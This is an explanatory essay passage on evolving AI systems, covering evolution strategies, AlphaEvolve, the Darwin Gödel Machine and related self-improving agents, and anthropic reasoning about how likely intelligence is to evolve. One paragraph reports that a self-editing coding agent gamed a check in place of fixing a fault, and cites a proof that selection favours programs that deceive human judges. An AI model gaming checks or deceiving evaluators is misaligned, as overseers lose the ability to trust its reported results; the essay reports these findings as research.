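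A Transformer of that shape has about five million parameters, so the largest population was within a factor of five of the parameter count. When Sarkar and colleagues improved a model with seven billion parameters, they used at most 8,192 mutants per update, almost a million times fewer than its parameters. The error formula suggests this should fail. It probably worked because a trained model already has most of the necessary abilities, so only a few kinds of change affect the score much, and noise in the other directions does little harm. Untrained brains don't have that advantage.

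Better sampling can still save computation. EGGROLL tests every mutation twice, once added to the network and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi test each mutation once and compare the result with the average score of the other mutants. With the same running time, their method did significantly better in 11 of 14 comparisons and significantly worse in none, on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

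### Letting a language model write the mutations

Since random changes are so wasteful, researchers have tried getting language models to propose the changes instead. This is a natural experiment on the bottleneck, because the programs still face an automatic score and only the source of variation improves. In 2025 Google DeepMind published results from AlphaEvolve, which works roughly like this:

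1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes another program that scores the results.
2. The system picks a parent and some other good programs from an archive that keeps a variety of solutions.
3. Gemini language models read these programs and propose an edit to the parent.
4. The scoring program runs the edited version, often starting with easy tests to weed out failures.
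5. Promising versions go into the archive, and the loop returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, from 1969, needed 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

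The AlphaEvolve paper also reports tests on two tasks with parts of the system removed. The system did worse with only a smaller language model, which shows that the quality of the mutations mattered. It also did worse without evolution, when the models kept editing the same starting program, so the models couldn't replace selection.

Wagner and Altenberg used ordinary source code as their example of an encoding that evolution can't improve, because randomly altering its letters doesn't produce better programs. But AlphaEvolve does evolve ordinary source code, using a language model that can make changes that leave a program working. The encoding was unsuitable only for random mutation. An engineer who tested encodings with random mutation alone would have rejected source code, even though it works very well with better mutations.

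The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea to coding agents. An agent here is a language model plus the software that lets it read files, edit them and run tests. The language model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the software around it:

1. Pick an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
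2. Have a language model study the agent's failures and suggest an improvement.
3. Let the agent edit its own code to make that improvement.
4. Score the new agent on a set of programming tasks.
5. Keep it in the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. Scores rose less when the team kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, or used a fixed agent to make the edits.

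Later systems have improved both the mutations and the choice of parents. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025) found a record solution to a circle-packing problem after trying only about 150 programs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) rates agents by the scores of their descendants, because its team found that an agent's own score predicts those poorly. The team reports better coding agents with less computation.

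Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows why descendants matter so much. In his purely theoretical model, people decide how many copies each program gets, while the programs write their own successors. Suppose one program gets eight copies, but its descendants only replace themselves, while another program and all its descendants get two copies each. After ten generations, the first line has eight programs and the second has 1,024. Without further assumptions, fitness in this model doesn't have to rise, because a good program might write worse and worse successors. But if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of programs like itself, fitness approaches the highest level that the programs can reach.

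These systems still depend on their fitness functions. The AlphaEvolve team says the system's main limitation is that it needs an automatic scoring program, which rules out problems that require physical experiments. Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that are better at coding tasks are also better at improving themselves, and one of their agents gamed a check instead of fixing the fault. Harris proves that if deceiving human judges increases a program's fitness, evolution selects for deception along with ability, so he suggests basing reproduction on objective tests. Such tests work for matrix multiplication, but nobody has one for general intelligence.

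So variation was a bottleneck on these problems, which already had a good score. As mutation becomes more efficient, progress depends more on having a good score for other problems.

The results are less informative about evolving intelligence from nothing, because the language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code, and each mutation draws on what people have already worked out. It is also unclear whether the models could generate useful changes to the connections of a worm-sized brain, since people have written little about which changes would help.

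Model-written mutations also take much more computation than random ones. If a model uses 10^11 parameters for each token, writing an edit of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. Running a honeybee-sized brain for a simulated minute takes 6 × 10^10 FLOP, or about 3,000 times less. With small brains, writing the mutations would therefore take more computation than any other part of the run. With the same neuron model, running a human-sized brain for a minute takes about 30 times as much computation as the edit (or 300 times at Cotra's higher estimate of 10^15 FLOPS), so a good suggestion would easily be worth the extra computation.

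### How much luck evolution needed

The evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't show that it was likely, because anyone who asks how likely it was must live on a planet where it happened. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

Shulman and Bostrom compare two ways of reasoning about it. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group, such as all humans. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for theories in which more observers exist.

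They illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You wake up in one of the rooms and later learn that its number is ten or lower.

| | Before you learn the number | After you learn the number |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely |
| SIA | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

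On SSA, waking up isn't evidence for heads or tails, because someone wakes up either way. Learning that you have a low number then favours heads, since everyone has a low number after heads but only 1% do after tails. On SIA, waking up already favours tails by a factor of 100, because there are 100 times as many people after tails, and learning that you have a low number cancels this out.

We can replace the rooms with planets. On SSA, if the group is all evolved intelligent beings, we can't infer from our own evolution whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, because every member of the group comes from a planet where it evolved. Other evidence can still help, such as the intelligence that evolved separately in octopuses and crows. But Shulman points out that this has three possible explanations: human-level intelligence is easy to evolve, the final step from animal to human intelligence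 is hard, or our common ancestor happened to have a brain that was unusually easy to extend.

SIA strongly favours easy intelligence. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life instead of one in 10^1000, there are about 10^1000 times as many observers like us, so SIA multiplies the odds of the easy theory over the hard one by that factor. Someone who accepts SIA should still believe the easy theory even if all the other evidence favoured the hard one by a trillion trillion to one. Many people distrust such certainty when it rests on almost no data. SIA also implies that the universe certainly contains infinitely many observers like us, provided this had a nonzero prior probability.

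Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, even under the self-indication assumption (SIA), intelligence could evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system. Nobody can currently rule out that a faithful simulation of Earth would usually produce nothing more intelligent than a crow.

A perfect fitness function wouldn't remove this problem, because selection can only choose among the variants that happen to arise. In Avida, 50 populations had the same encoding, mutation rate and full set of rewards, but only 23 evolved EQU. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

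**1 − (1 − p)^n**

At Avida's success rate of 46%, four runs give a more than 90% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of one in a thousand, reaching 90% takes about 2,300 runs. Each further tenfold drop in the success rate multiplies the total computation by ten, so a rate of one in a million would cancel six orders of magnitude of savings elsewhere.

An engineer can build in some of what evolution may have needed luck to produce. Nervous systems apparently evolved only once, but a simulation can start with neurons. Shulman and Bostrom warn that simulated neurons might still lack some subtle feature that matters, or that our distant ancestors may have had an obscure genetic mechanism that made later intelligence possible.

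The engineer can also save progress and reuse it in later runs, whereas evolution on one planet couldn't build on progress made on another. Suppose the path to intelligence has six hard steps, and each run has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each one. A run that has to pass all six has a one-in-a-million chance of success. But if the engineer copies the first population that passes a step and starts every new run from there, each step takes about ten runs, so all six take about 60 shorter runs. This works only if the engineer can recognise which population has passed a step, which requires a fitness function that rewards the right stepping stones.
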